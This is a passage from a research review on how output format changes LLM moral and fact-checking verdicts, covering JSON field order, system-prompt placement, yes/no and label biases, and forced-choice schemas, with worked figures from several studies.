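Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tested both kinds of dependence in fact-checking with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model fills in the words of a reply in any order, so Devasier could insert a false verdict into the JSON and have the model write the justification around it. In 44% of cases the justification contradicted the false verdict. In the other 56% it went along with the verdict or failed in some other way, mostly through bad logic or invented facts. Devasier then kept these justifications unchanged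 and had the model fill in only the verdict. The verdict was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when a human fact-checker wrote the justification.

### What order does when there is a right answer

Yu and colleagues found that writing the answer before the reasoning lowered accuracy on mathematics by up to 67% in relative terms for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model. LLaDA, which isn't restricted to left-to-right order, lost at most 14%, which suggests that the writing order causes much of Qwen's drop. In a second post from 2024, *Structured outputs: don't put the cart before the horse*, Castillo had GPT-4o answer reasoning questions in JSON. It got 46.7% right with the reasoning field first and 33.3% with the answer field first.

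The effect was much smaller in Devasier's fact-checking test, where the evidence was already in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.7% with the verdict first and 72.5% with the justification first. Qwen3-8B, which could reason before it replied, scored 89.5% and 88.0% in the same order. Putting the justification first probably helps most when the model has to reason step by step and has nowhere else to do it.

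When models grade open-ended answers, putting the verdict before the explanation can be the better choice. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two judge models decide whether medical and scientific answers met given criteria, and changed only the order of the two JSON fields. Putting the verdict first made the judges more likely to give positive verdicts, so they identified more of the answers that met a criterion but missed more of those that did not. It also made the explanations support the verdicts more often in seven of eight settings, as one would expect if the model writes the explanation to fit a verdict it has already given. Agreement between the two fields is therefore weak evidence that the explanation describes how the model reached its verdict.

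*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) likewise found that a judge model's scores agreed better with human ratings when it gave the score before the explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weaker judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it.

Putting the explanation first doesn't guarantee that it determines the verdict either. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a model's final answer could be predicted from its internal activations before it had written any reasoning. Altering those activations could change the answer, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new one. If the verdict on the nurse is already fixed as "wrong" before the model writes its explanation, putting the explanation first may only delay that verdict.

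### The Reddit experiment

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's main study of posts from r/AmItheAsshole used a prompt that asked for the verdict first and put the instructions and the post in one message. The model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that there was insufficient information. The study tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, all at a temperature of 0.4.

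Rewording the closing line of a post can change a model's verdict. In one post, the narrator's girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asked him to make her an Earl Grey. He asked if she was sure and tried to nudge her out of it, which upset her. Three of the four models blamed no one, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. Three models now blamed him. Claude's explanation called him "paternalistic", although his behavior towards her had not changed.

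The researchers changed the story's wording here, so the case isn't evidence about field order. But it does show why verdict-first explanations are hard to interpret. Claude wrote "paternalistic" after the verdict, so we can't tell whether that thought led to the blame or merely accompanied it.

To test the elicitation format, the researchers used three other protocols. In the first, they asked for the explanation before the verdict. In the second, they moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate block of text where developers tell a model how to behave, and left only the post in the user's message. In the third, they removed the instructions and sent only the post.

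The researchers ran these protocols on a sample of 1,200 texts, made up of 100 original posts and 100 of each of the eleven kinds of altered post. Each group of 100 contains 25 texts from each of four verdict categories, based on GPT-4.1's first-run verdicts. They left out the fifth category, insufficient information, because models seldom chose it when they had to pick a label. Four models produced 14,400 answers under the three new protocols, which the researchers compared with the verdict-first answers.

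The flip rates in the table come only from the 100 unaltered posts in this sample. Each rate compares the protocol named at the top of its column with the verdict-first protocol. The noise floors come from the main study.

| Model | Noise floor | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | Bare post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
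| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

The verdict flipped in 28.0% of cases between the explanation-first and system-prompt versions, which differ in both field order and instruction placement. In 35.2% of cases, the three structured protocols did not all give the same verdict.

The protocols also changed which verdicts were common. Models put all the blame on one side in 71.0% of verdict-first answers, 67.2% of explanation-first answers and 78.8% of system-prompt answers. They therefore blamed both sides or neither slightly more often when the explanation came before the verdict. The paper also reports an increase in the combined share of these two verdicts, from 15.2% for verdict-first to 20.5% for explanation-first, but those figures do not fit the others. If 67.2% of explanation-first verdicts blame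 one side and 0.2% give no verdict, about 33% must blame both or neither.

### How much of the difference is due to the format?

Some of these flips would have happened without a change of protocol, but the average noise floor of 8.3%, or about 5.5% when counted between pairs of runs, is far below 22.8%.

However, the 8.3% floor and the flip rates come from different mixes of posts. In the main study, 55.6% of verdicts blamed only the other party, which is also the most stable verdict. By design, only a quarter of the posts in the protocol sample had that verdict, and half were posts on which GPT-4.1 blamed everyone or no one. Verdicts on those posts are less stable because the models are more undecided about them. Rerunning the same prompt on this sample would probably have produced more than 8.3% disagreement.

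We can roughly estimate how much the balancing matters. Across all four protocols, including the bare post, the verdict changed at least once in 40.5% of cases that began with blame for the other party, and in about 80% of cases in each of the other three categories. The average is about 71% with equal weights, but falls to about 58% with 55.6% of the weight on blame for the other party. If field order followed the same pattern, the flip rate from changing it would be about 19% on an ordinary selection of Reddit posts, instead of 22.8%. That is still well above the noise, although the correction for field order alone could be larger.

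The figures for individual models are less certain because each rests on 100 posts, which gives a margin of error of roughly 6 to 10 percentage points. Claude's 11% for the system prompt and DeepSeek's 19% could be little more than noise. GPT-4.1's 39% is too large to be mostly noise, even though GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four when the researchers reran the same prompt. Consistency on reruns evidently doesn't show that a model will give the same verdict in another format. But the researchers used GPT-4.1's verdicts to determine the sample, so exactly half of its starting verdicts were of the two mixed kinds. This may have inflated its rates compared with those of the other models.

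Many flips don't change whether the model blames the narrator, for example when it goes from blaming the narrator to blaming everyone, so the researchers counted the flips that do. There were 2,384 flips with explanation-first and the system prompt together, over all 1,200 texts (the researchers' total minus their count for the bare posts). Of these, 940 cleared a narrator whom the model had blamed in the verdict-first format, and 295 blamed a narrator whom it had cleared. The two changes therefore changed whether the model blamed the narrator in about 13% of 9,600 comparisons, usually in the narrator's favour.

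Part of that tilt might come from the sample, because the researchers chose unusually many posts on which GPT-4.1 had blamed the narrator in one particular run. Some of those verdicts will have been chance departures from the more common view that the other party was at fault, and a new run under any protocol would tend to reverse them. GPT-4.1 rarely changes its verdict between runs, so this probably explains only a small part of the tilt.

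Another figure in the abstract, 35.7%, is easy to misread. It is the share of cases in which the verdict matched across "all three protocols", whereas the similar 35.2% above measures change. It fits the three new protocols, which include the bare post and across which the verdict changed in 55.8% to 73.8% of cases, depending on the model. It cannot refer to the three structured protocols, because the appendix puts agreement across all three at 58.6% to 67.8% for individual models and about 61% overall. A reader who took the 35.7% as a result about field order and placement would greatly overestimate their effect.

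### Whether the change in order was clean

The explanation-first comparison nearly isolates the effect of field order, because the two published prompts use the same five labels and definitions and differ mainly in what they ask for first. Both prompts describe the order in words without showing a JSON template, so the result depends on the models having written the fields in the requested order.

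Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, also tested the effect of order on a moral task. They wrote 640 versions of the trolley problem in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The model either chose whom to save and then explained the choice, or reasoned step by step and then chose. Their utility score runs from 0, if a model always saves the smaller group, to 1, if it always saves the larger. The score averaged 0.641 across many models when the choice came first and 0.792 when the reasoning came first.

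Random variation would not produce such a large shift in one direction. The shift is a net figure, so some choices may have moved the other way and offset part of it. The instruction to think step by step may have contributed as well as the order, since explaining a choice already made doesn't require working through the options. Samway and colleagues suspect that a model forced to choose immediately relies more on associations with the people described, such as a doctor or a criminal, and less on the numbers.

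The explanations changed as well. A judge model sorted the reasons into consequentialist ones, which concern outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and deontological ones, which concern duties and rules. The share of consequentialist reasons exceeded that of deontological ones by 23 percentage points when the models explained their choices afterwards, but by 5 points when they reasoned first. So the models cited outcomes less when they reasoned first, even though they saved the larger group more often. Someone who read only the explanation field would have misjudged which order produced the more outcome-focused choices.

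In the Reddit study, writing the explanation first spread the blame more widely, and in the trolley study it led models to save more people. These results do not establish that one order is right, because there is no answer key that could show the changes to be errors.

### Moving the instructions to the system prompt

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the instructions in the system prompt as identical to those in the user's message, but their published prompts differ. The system-prompt version shortens the definitions of the five verdicts, specifies a JSON object with the keys "judgment" and "explanation", and tells the model to return nothing else. The verdict-first prompt for the same posts describes the label and the explanation in ordinary sentences. The prompts compared in the 22.5% flip rate therefore differ in wording and in how explicitly they request JSON, as well as in where the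 instructions appear. Parikh's word-choice experiment showed that an explicit request can change answers by itself.

Studies of rule-following have isolated the effect of position more carefully. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on an essay task with up to 160 rules, placing the same block of rules either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. At 160 rules, putting them in the user's message instead of the system prompt raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for a smaller Qwen model, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Position affected compliance more than the format of the rules did in four of the five models.

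An earlier paper, *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), found that most of the leading models it tested followed instructions less well in the system prompt than in the user's message. Its explanation is that learning to follow precise instructions in user messages does not automatically carry over to system messages, so developers may have to train for that separately.

Position alone can therefore change what a model does, and the direction depends on the model. That fits the wide spread in the Reddit study, from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1. However, following a rule about an essay is a different task from judging a person. A model might return a label as instructed in both positions and still choose different labels. Measuring how much position contributes to the 22.5% would require repeating the Reddit test with the same wording in both places.

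### What the 55% figure compares

Sending the post alone removed not only the JSON format but also the list of verdicts, their definitions, the one-paragraph limit and the statement that the model was a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas. It also removed the researchers' request for a judgment, although many narrators ask in their posts who was in the wrong. Many replies offered sympathy and practical advice.

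On the unaltered posts, 21.0% of these replies were classed as "no verdict", compared with 0.2% for the explanation-first format and 2.0% for the system prompt. The share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% with the verdict-first format to 9.2% without any format. The paper introduces the 38.2% among its results for the unaltered posts but gives the comparison after switching to the full sample, so it is unclear which texts the comparison covers. Someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot may want comfort or advice, and a reply that offers either doesn't necessarily contradict the verdict the model would give if asked.

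The replies also had no judgment field, so a second model coded them into the five verdict categories. Two people who coded a validation sample by hand agreed on the category for 66.1% of replies (kappa 0.57). When they only had to decide whether the reply blamed the narrator, they agreed on 88.7% (kappa 0.76).

The coding model did worse on the five categories, matching one person on 47.5% of the validation replies and the other on 55.9%. At that error rate, it would have reported a flip in about half of the replies even if every reply had implied the same verdict as the JSON field. Its true error rate was probably lower, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous replies in the validation sample. It also labeled 40% of that sample "no verdict", while the two people gave that label to 15% and 19%. If it overcounted by the same factor in the other replies, the 21.0% would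 be closer to 8% or 10%. The coding model may also have read some mild criticism as neutral advice, which would make the fall in blame look larger than it was.

It is also unclear which model coded the replies. The methods section and the validation results name GPT-4.1-mini, but the protocol overview and a note to the main results name Gemini. If Gemini coded the replies, the agreement figures for GPT-4.1-mini do not measure Gemini's errors.

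Results on the coarser question of whether the narrator was to blame are more dependable, because the coding model agreed well with both people on it (kappas of 0.79 to 0.90). Across the full sample, switching from verdict-first to the bare post produced 1,642 flips, a count that seems to exclude replies without a verdict. Of these, 775 moved the narrator from blamed to cleared and 100 from cleared to blamed, together about 18% of the 4,800 comparisons. Another 16% changed the verdict but not whether the narrator was to blame. These two groups and the 21% of replies coded as having no verdict add up to almost exactly the reported 55%.

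The models reached the opposite conclusion about the narrator in about one case in six, not in more than half. Nearly nine times out of ten, the reply without a format was the more lenient one. The effect is substantial, but the experiment cannot show whether it comes from the missing JSON, the missing list of verdicts or the missing request to judge.

### Reasoning before the first field

Many newer models can write hidden reasoning before their visible reply. In principle, this should make field order less important, because the reasoning comes before the verdict even when the verdict is the object's first field. The explanation-first formula applies again, with the hidden reasoning replacing e.

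Hidden reasoning did not stop verdicts from changing with the protocol. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models on the 1,200 texts with the three structured protocols and report an overall flip rate of 19.4%, though the agreement rates in their appendix imply an average of about 22% for any two protocols. The fairest comparisons are between closely related models. Any two protocols agreed 77.6% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and 78.8% with it. The figures were 70.8% for DeepSeek V3 and 73.0% for DeepSeek R1, its reasoning version. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 85.1%, compared with 71.1% for GPT-4.1, but those two models differ in more than their reasoning.

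The gains may be this small partly because the models often leaned towards a verdict before they had weighed both sides. A judge model examined the reasoning of the three models that reveal it, ignoring any opening summary of the post. It found this early leaning in the first third of the analysis in 58.3% of the texts.

More recent models changed fewer verdicts in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026). Five models judged 100 scenarios in JSON, with the verdict fields before the reasoning field. Madur compared each model's majority verdict from three runs with hidden reasoning on and three with it off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each changed 1% of their verdicts, GPT-5.5 changed 6%, DeepSeek V3.1 changed 8% and Qwen3.5 changed 9%. Repeated runs within a single setting disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, so some of these changes may be noise.

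The models more often changed the ethical theory they named in support of the verdict, such as utilitarianism, doing so in 9% to 19% of scenarios. Verdicts may have flipped less often partly because the models had only two to choose from instead of five, and because many of the scenarios were textbook dilemmas that were probably in their training data. The average amount of reasoning also varied, from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Madur kept the fields in the same order throughout, so reversing them might change more of these models' verdicts than hidden reasoning did.

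## How answer words, labels and listing order change a moral verdict

Even when the order of the fields is fixed, whoever writes the prompt must choose a word or code for each verdict, such as "yes", "true" or "B". If the prompt lists the permitted answers, the writer must also choose their order. Either choice can create a response-form bias, meaning that it shifts the model's answer for reasons unrelated to the case.

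### A tendency to answer "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that language models favoured inaction more strongly than people did in realistic moral dilemmas. But a model's "no" to "Should you do it?" could reflect either a preference for inaction or just a bias toward the word "no".

In a second study, with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions while keeping the physical action the same. For the nurse, one version might ask whether she should tell the patient the truth, and the other whether she should hide it. Anyone who answers "no" to one should answer "yes" to the other. People had no general preference for either word, but every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so the wording influenced which action those models endorsed. According to PsyPost's *New research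 reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, this yes-no bias appeared across models, prompting methods and types of dilemma. 404 Media reports that Cheung and colleagues suggest companies may introduce the bias when they fine-tune a model to behave as a chatbot should.

### "Case 1" or "(A)"

Labels with no moral meaning can also change a verdict. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined a study in which Takemoto gave language models dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. Each prompt described two things a car with failed brakes could do, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the model named the better case. Takemoto used many such choices to estimate how strongly each model preferred, for example, sparing the young over the old, and concluded that the models agreed with people in several respects.

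Oh and Demberg first reproduced the results for Llama 2 7B, using 50,000 scenarios. When they renamed the cases "(A)" and "(B)", the model's decisions changed, often to the opposite. Its estimated preferences also changed noticeably when they kept the original labels but swapped them between the two cases.

Oh and Demberg also found that the earlier data had split the victims' features unevenly between the two labels. If Case 1 spared the younger group in 60% of scenarios (an invented figure) and the older group in the other 40%, a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to prefer the young by 20 percentage points without considering age. Once they had balanced the data, some models showed no significant preference on several dimensions and seemed to choose at random. In scenarios where no values conflicted, accuracy stayed high even when the prompt changed, so the labels mattered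 most when the scenario had no clear answer.

### What a single yes/no answer combines

Suppose a prompt asks, "Do you approve of the nurse's lie? Answer only with yes or no", and the model answers "yes". We can't tell from this answer alone whether the model approves of the lie, tends to write "yes", or tends to pick the first option listed, which here is also "yes".

Asking the opposite question as well makes it possible to separate the judgment from the habits. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang uses pairs of questions that are identical except for one word, such as "Do you approve of the nurse's lie?" and "Do you oppose the nurse's lie?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the lie on the first question, by answering "yes". Let p₋ be the probability that it supports the lie on the second, by answering "no". Two quantities then summarise the pair:

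z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first, z, measures the model's stance, from −1 if the model always opposes the lie to 1 if it always supports it. The second, b, measures bias. It is 0 if the answers to the two questions imply the same stance, 1 if the model answers "yes" to both, and −1 if "no" to both.

For example, suppose p₊ is 0.8 and p₋ is 0.3. The model answers "yes" 80% of the time when asked whether it approves of the lie, and 70% of the time when asked whether it opposes the lie. Its stance is z = 0.8 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.1, slightly in favour, while its bias is b = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, strongly towards "yes". A researcher who asked only one of the questions would report that the model usually approves or usually disapproves, depending on which one they asked.

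The bias b also determines the overall share of "yes" answers, which is (1 + b) / 2, or 75% in this example. A model without bias would answer "yes" to half the questions in such pairs, whatever its moral views.

### Separating the word from its position

A bias of 0.5 could come from the word "yes" or from its being listed first in "yes or no". To find out which, Huang asks both questions again with the options reversed, as "no or yes". The table shows how four hypothetical models would answer the four forms.

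| Question and printed options | Approves of the lie | Always writes "no" | Always picks the second option | Always gives the negative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? yes or no | yes | no | no | no |
| Oppose? yes or no | no | no | no | no |
| Approve? no or yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Oppose? no or yes | no | no | yes | no |

If a researcher used only the first two forms, the model that always writes "no" would look the same as the one that always picks the second option. The last two forms tell them apart. With b measured in each printed order, the split is:

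word = (b with "yes" first + b with "no" first) / 2

position = (b with "yes" first − b with "no" first) / 2

If b is 0.5 with "yes" first and 0.1 with "no" first, the word term is 0.3 and the position term is 0.2. This model is biased toward "yes" in either position and toward whichever option comes first. A researcher who used only the customary order, with "yes" first, would see the sum of the two terms, 0.5.

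In Huang's tests, which used questions taken from Cheung and colleagues or modelled on theirs, the order of the answer options strongly affected one model, Claude Haiku 4.5 without hidden reasoning. It gave compatible answers to the two versions of a dilemma only 6% of the time when the prompt offered "yes or no", but 67% of the time when the prompt offered "no or yes". Much of its apparent preference for "no" was therefore a preference for the second option. Reversing the options raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's figure only from 6% to 21%, so the word itself seems to matter more for that model.

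### Verdict attachment

The table's columns for "always writes 'no'" and "always gives the negative verdict" are identical. In an ordinary yes/no question, "yes" always expresses the affirmative verdict, so the word term includes any bias toward the word itself and any bias toward the verdict it expresses.

Huang separates them by giving the answers arbitrary labels. One prompt uses "A" for yes and "B" for no, and another reverses the meanings. Two verbs, two assignments of the letters and two printed orders give eight forms. Across these, each letter means "yes" half the time and comes first half the time, and the affirmative verdict supports the action half the time. An unbiased model would therefore give the affirmative verdict half the time. Huang calls any excess "verdict attachment" and measures it as the share of affirmative verdicts minus the share of negative ones.

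The study covers ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Most ran with more than one setting for hidden reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations. They answered questions about twenty dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. The main averages use eighteen of these dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

The table shows seven of the configurations. Negative values mean a pull towards "no", towards the second option, or towards the negative verdict.

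| Model and reasoning setting | Bias with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, off | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, off | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
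| GPT-5.6 Luna, off | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.5, high | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 | +0.03 |

A bias of −0.91 means that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to about 95% of the questions that offered "yes or no", whether they asked if it approved or if it opposed. Almost all of this bias comes from the word and its position, since the model's verdict attachment is indistinguishable from zero. The exact split is less certain than the total because only 43% of the model's sets of four matching answers were complete, and most of the unusable answers came from prompts that listed "no" first.

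GPT-5.6 Luna shows the opposite pattern. Its bias of −0.08 would pass most checks that use a pair of opposite questions. But with the letters, it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, often agreeing both that it approved of an action and that it opposed it. The verdict attachment was similar with the digits 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39). Claude Sonnet 5 was less consistent, with +0.25 for the digits and −0.10 for the signs.

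These effects also appeared on new dilemmas, at least for Claude Haiku 4.5. Huang gave it ten, five of them about AI, and found a word term of −0.49 and a position term of −0.32, close to the earlier values.

### Could the contradictory answers be sincere?

The method assumes that approving and opposing are opposites. Someone with no opinion about the nurse's lie could truthfully answer "no" both when asked whether they approve of it and when asked whether they oppose it. They would get a bias of −1 even though the word "no" had not influenced them.

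Neutrality could explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's results with ordinary yes/no answers, but not its results with letters. A neutral model would also choose whichever letter meant "no", so its verdict attachment would be strongly negative instead of +0.04. Neutrality cannot explain GPT-5.6 Luna's results either, because a neutral model would not both approve and oppose.

It is less clear why Luna's verdict attachment does not show up in ordinary yes/no questions. Huang treats it as present but concealed there, which could happen if Luna avoided the word "yes" about as strongly as it favoured the affirmative verdict. But when Huang used "I do" and "I do not" as labels and swapped their meanings, Luna favoured "I do" (+0.29), the opposite of what that explanation requires. The attachment may arise only when a model has to translate its verdict into an assigned code. The prompts also still contained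 "yes" and "no", because they had to explain what each label meant.

Luna's result also depends on how the opposite question is worded. Huang repeated the experiment using the method of Cheung and colleagues, which replaces the whole question instead of one verb. In the nurse's case, this would mean asking whether she should tell the truth and whether she should hide it. Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, while its bias in ordinary yes/no questions grew from −0.08 to −0.35. The +0.42 is therefore specific to "approve" and "oppose", and another pair of opposite questions could give a very different figure.

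The two Claude models tested this way became even more likely to answer "no". The bias went from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5. These models' answers were less inconsistent when the two questions in a pair differed in one verb than when each question asked about a course of action directly.

### What hidden reasoning repaired

The largest biases shrank when models reasoned before answering. Huang gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens each. Sonnet's bias went from −0.91 to −0.22, and Haiku's went from −0.74 to −0.42. Claude Opus 5's bias went from −0.32 to −0.04 at its maximum reasoning setting. Reasoning also almost eliminated Opus 5's bias towards the letter B over the letter A, which went from −0.32 to +0.02.

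The word effect persisted in Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a word term of −0.15 without reasoning and −0.16 at the maximum reasoning setting. The position term shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but some of that change may have a cause other than reasoning, because Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others. A related measure of the position effect in this model had roughly halved between June and August even without reasoning, although the model's identifier did not change. The measure of yes-no bias stayed at −0.273 over the same period.

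As the reasoning setting rose from none to low to high, GPT-5.6 Luna's bias in ordinary questions barely changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22. Anyone looking only at the ordinary questions would have missed this effect. For GPT-5.4 mini, the low setting raised the bias from +0.01 to +0.19, and the high setting lowered it only to +0.11.

Turning reasoning on also doesn't guarantee that a model will reason. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 used none in 99% of its answers, and Luna used none in 60%. A developer who relies on reasoning to correct a judgment field therefore needs to check how many reasoning tokens the model used.

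### Field names with opposite meanings

These figures all come from models answering plain questions with a word, letter or symbol rather than filling in JSON fields, so applying the results to field design is an inference.

In JSON, the closest parallel to the wording of a yes/no question is the name of a true/false field. `{"is_wrong": true}` and `{"is_acceptable": false}` express the same judgment of the nurse. Changing the name from "is_wrong" to "is_acceptable" reverses which value means she did wrong, much as changing "approve" to "oppose" in a question reverses what "yes" means.

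Suppose a model is evenly divided about the nurse and has a pull towards "true" as strong as Luna's +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. It would write "true" in about 71% of runs, whether the field was named "is_wrong" or "is_acceptable". The recorded verdict would therefore be against her in about 71% of runs with "is_wrong" but only 29% with "is_acceptable". If the model instead had a pull towards "false" as strong as Claude Sonnet 4.5's towards "no", it would nearly always write "false", which would mean that the lie was not wrong under "is_wrong" and that it was not acceptable under "is_acceptable".

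The same field name could therefore make one model look harsh and another look lenient. If a developer replaced the model behind a product and kept the field "is_wrong", the share of cases judged wrong could change even if both models had the same moral stance. The effect should be much smaller in cases where the model has a firm view. Huang found that the answers to opposite questions agreed on such dilemmas and differed mainly where a separate graded scale showed the model was nearly undecided.

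These effects might not be the same size in JSON fields. A model may favor "true" less strongly than "yes", and it may have learned different habits for filling in JSON than for answering questions. The position effect may not apply if the prompt never lists "true" and "false" as options. It could apply to a closed list such as "wrong" and "not wrong", but only if the model can see the list, which it can't when only the decoder uses the schema.

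"Wrong" and "acceptable" aren't perfect opposites either. Someone might say the nurse's lie was wrong but acceptable in the circumstances, so "true" in both fields could be a considered view. A field called "is_not_wrong" would be the exact opposite of "is_wrong", but the model would have to interpret a double negative whenever the value was "false".

To detect the bias reliably, a developer would have to ask for each field in a separate request. When both fields are in the same object, the model generates the second value after the first, so it can make the two agree even if it would have answered differently in separate requests. Averaging the two separate results, as z does, would cancel a bias towards "true" if it was equally strong under both names.

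A categorical field such as `{"verdict": "wrong"}` avoids "true" and "false", but it still ties the word to the judgment. Researchers can't reassign "wrong" to mean "acceptable" to measure how much the word itself affects the answer. They can reassign arbitrary codes, but a model may favor one code regardless of its meaning. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 5 chose the letter A only about 34% of the time when A stood for each verdict equally often, but it had almost no preference between the digits 1 and 2.

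The position effect can also reverse when the codes change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second option when the options were "yes" and "no" (−0.13) but towards the first when they were plus and minus signs (+0.13). A developer who measured the effect with one pair of codes and applied the same correction to another pair could make the bias worse.

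## What happens when the field has no value for "it depends"

A model's bias towards a word, label or position affects its verdict most when the model is nearly undecided. Many judgment fields accept only a definite verdict, so they cannot record that the model was undecided.

A model might answer "it depends" about the nurse for several reasons. It may find the considerations balanced and favour neither verdict (indifference). The story may leave out a fact that matters, such as whether the patient had asked never to be deceived (uncertainty). Or the model may judge that the lie was wrong if there was still time to phone the son and acceptable if there wasn't (a conditional judgment). A field that permits only "wrong" and "acceptable" will contain one of those words in every case.

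### How "it depends" becomes "wrong"

Suppose that a model, when free to answer as it likes, says "it depends" 50% of the time, "wrong" 30% and "acceptable" 20% (invented numbers). A developer then enforces a schema that permits only "wrong" and "acceptable". If the three answers begin with different tokens, constrained decoding gives

P("wrong") = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60

The field now contains "wrong" 60% of the time, although only 30% of the model's free answers condemned the nurse. At temperature zero, it contains "wrong" every time. The 60% figure also doesn't show how often the model would have declined to choose. A model that said "wrong" 60% of the time and "acceptable" 40% would produce the same figure as one that said "it depends" 95% of the time, "wrong" 3% and "acceptable" 2%.

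This calculation assumes that the prompt doesn't change. If the developer also lists the two permitted values in the prompt, the former "it depends" answers could go either way. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe this step for people and models who rate text. They separate the set of answers that a rater finds reasonable from the single answer the rater picks when forced. If we treat "it depends" as finding both verdicts reasonable, their model gives

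P("wrong") = 0.30 + 0.50 × f

where f is the chance of picking "wrong" when both seem reasonable. Plain masking amounts to f = 0.6. Depending on f, the field could contain "wrong" anywhere from 30% to 80% of the time, with no change in what the model finds reasonable. Two raters who agree completely about which verdicts are reasonable can therefore disagree in a forced choice. In a test on toxic comments, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual way of choosing a judge model, by its agreement with people's forced answers, could select one that performed 34% worse than the one their own method selected.

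When a model is undecided, the format of the question can determine the recorded answer. Didenko and colleagues forced a choice between two options in their benchmark of cultural values and always printed the options in the same order. In 129 of the 141 items where they could tell which option expressed the value being counted, that option came second. A model that picked the second option whenever it was undecided would appear to hold those values strongly. They report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but the pilot's details have not survived.

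Models also fill a required field when they have nothing to put in it. *PhantomFill* (2026) gave models inputs that lacked the information needed to answer a question, then required a value in JSON with no option for missing evidence. Nine open models invented a value in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet did so in 90%. Telling models not to invent values made no difference for four of the six tested with that instruction. In the nurse case, the model has a story to judge, so its verdict is not invented in the same sense, but it faces the same pressure to supply a value.

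### Letting models decline to choose

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much the permitted answers affect a measurement of a model's values. For every pair of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they asked 24 models which should generally take priority. These answers are the models' stated preferences. The models also chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, such as one faced by an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. The researchers counted each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action, and used the wins to rank the models' revealed preferences.

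In the forced version, the models had to pick a side. In the expanded version, they could also answer that the two were equal or that it depends. There, the models were neutral in 48.2% to 100% of their stated preferences. The researchers then compared each model's stated and revealed rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation |
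|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers available | Forced | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers available | Neutral answers available | Near zero or negative for many models |

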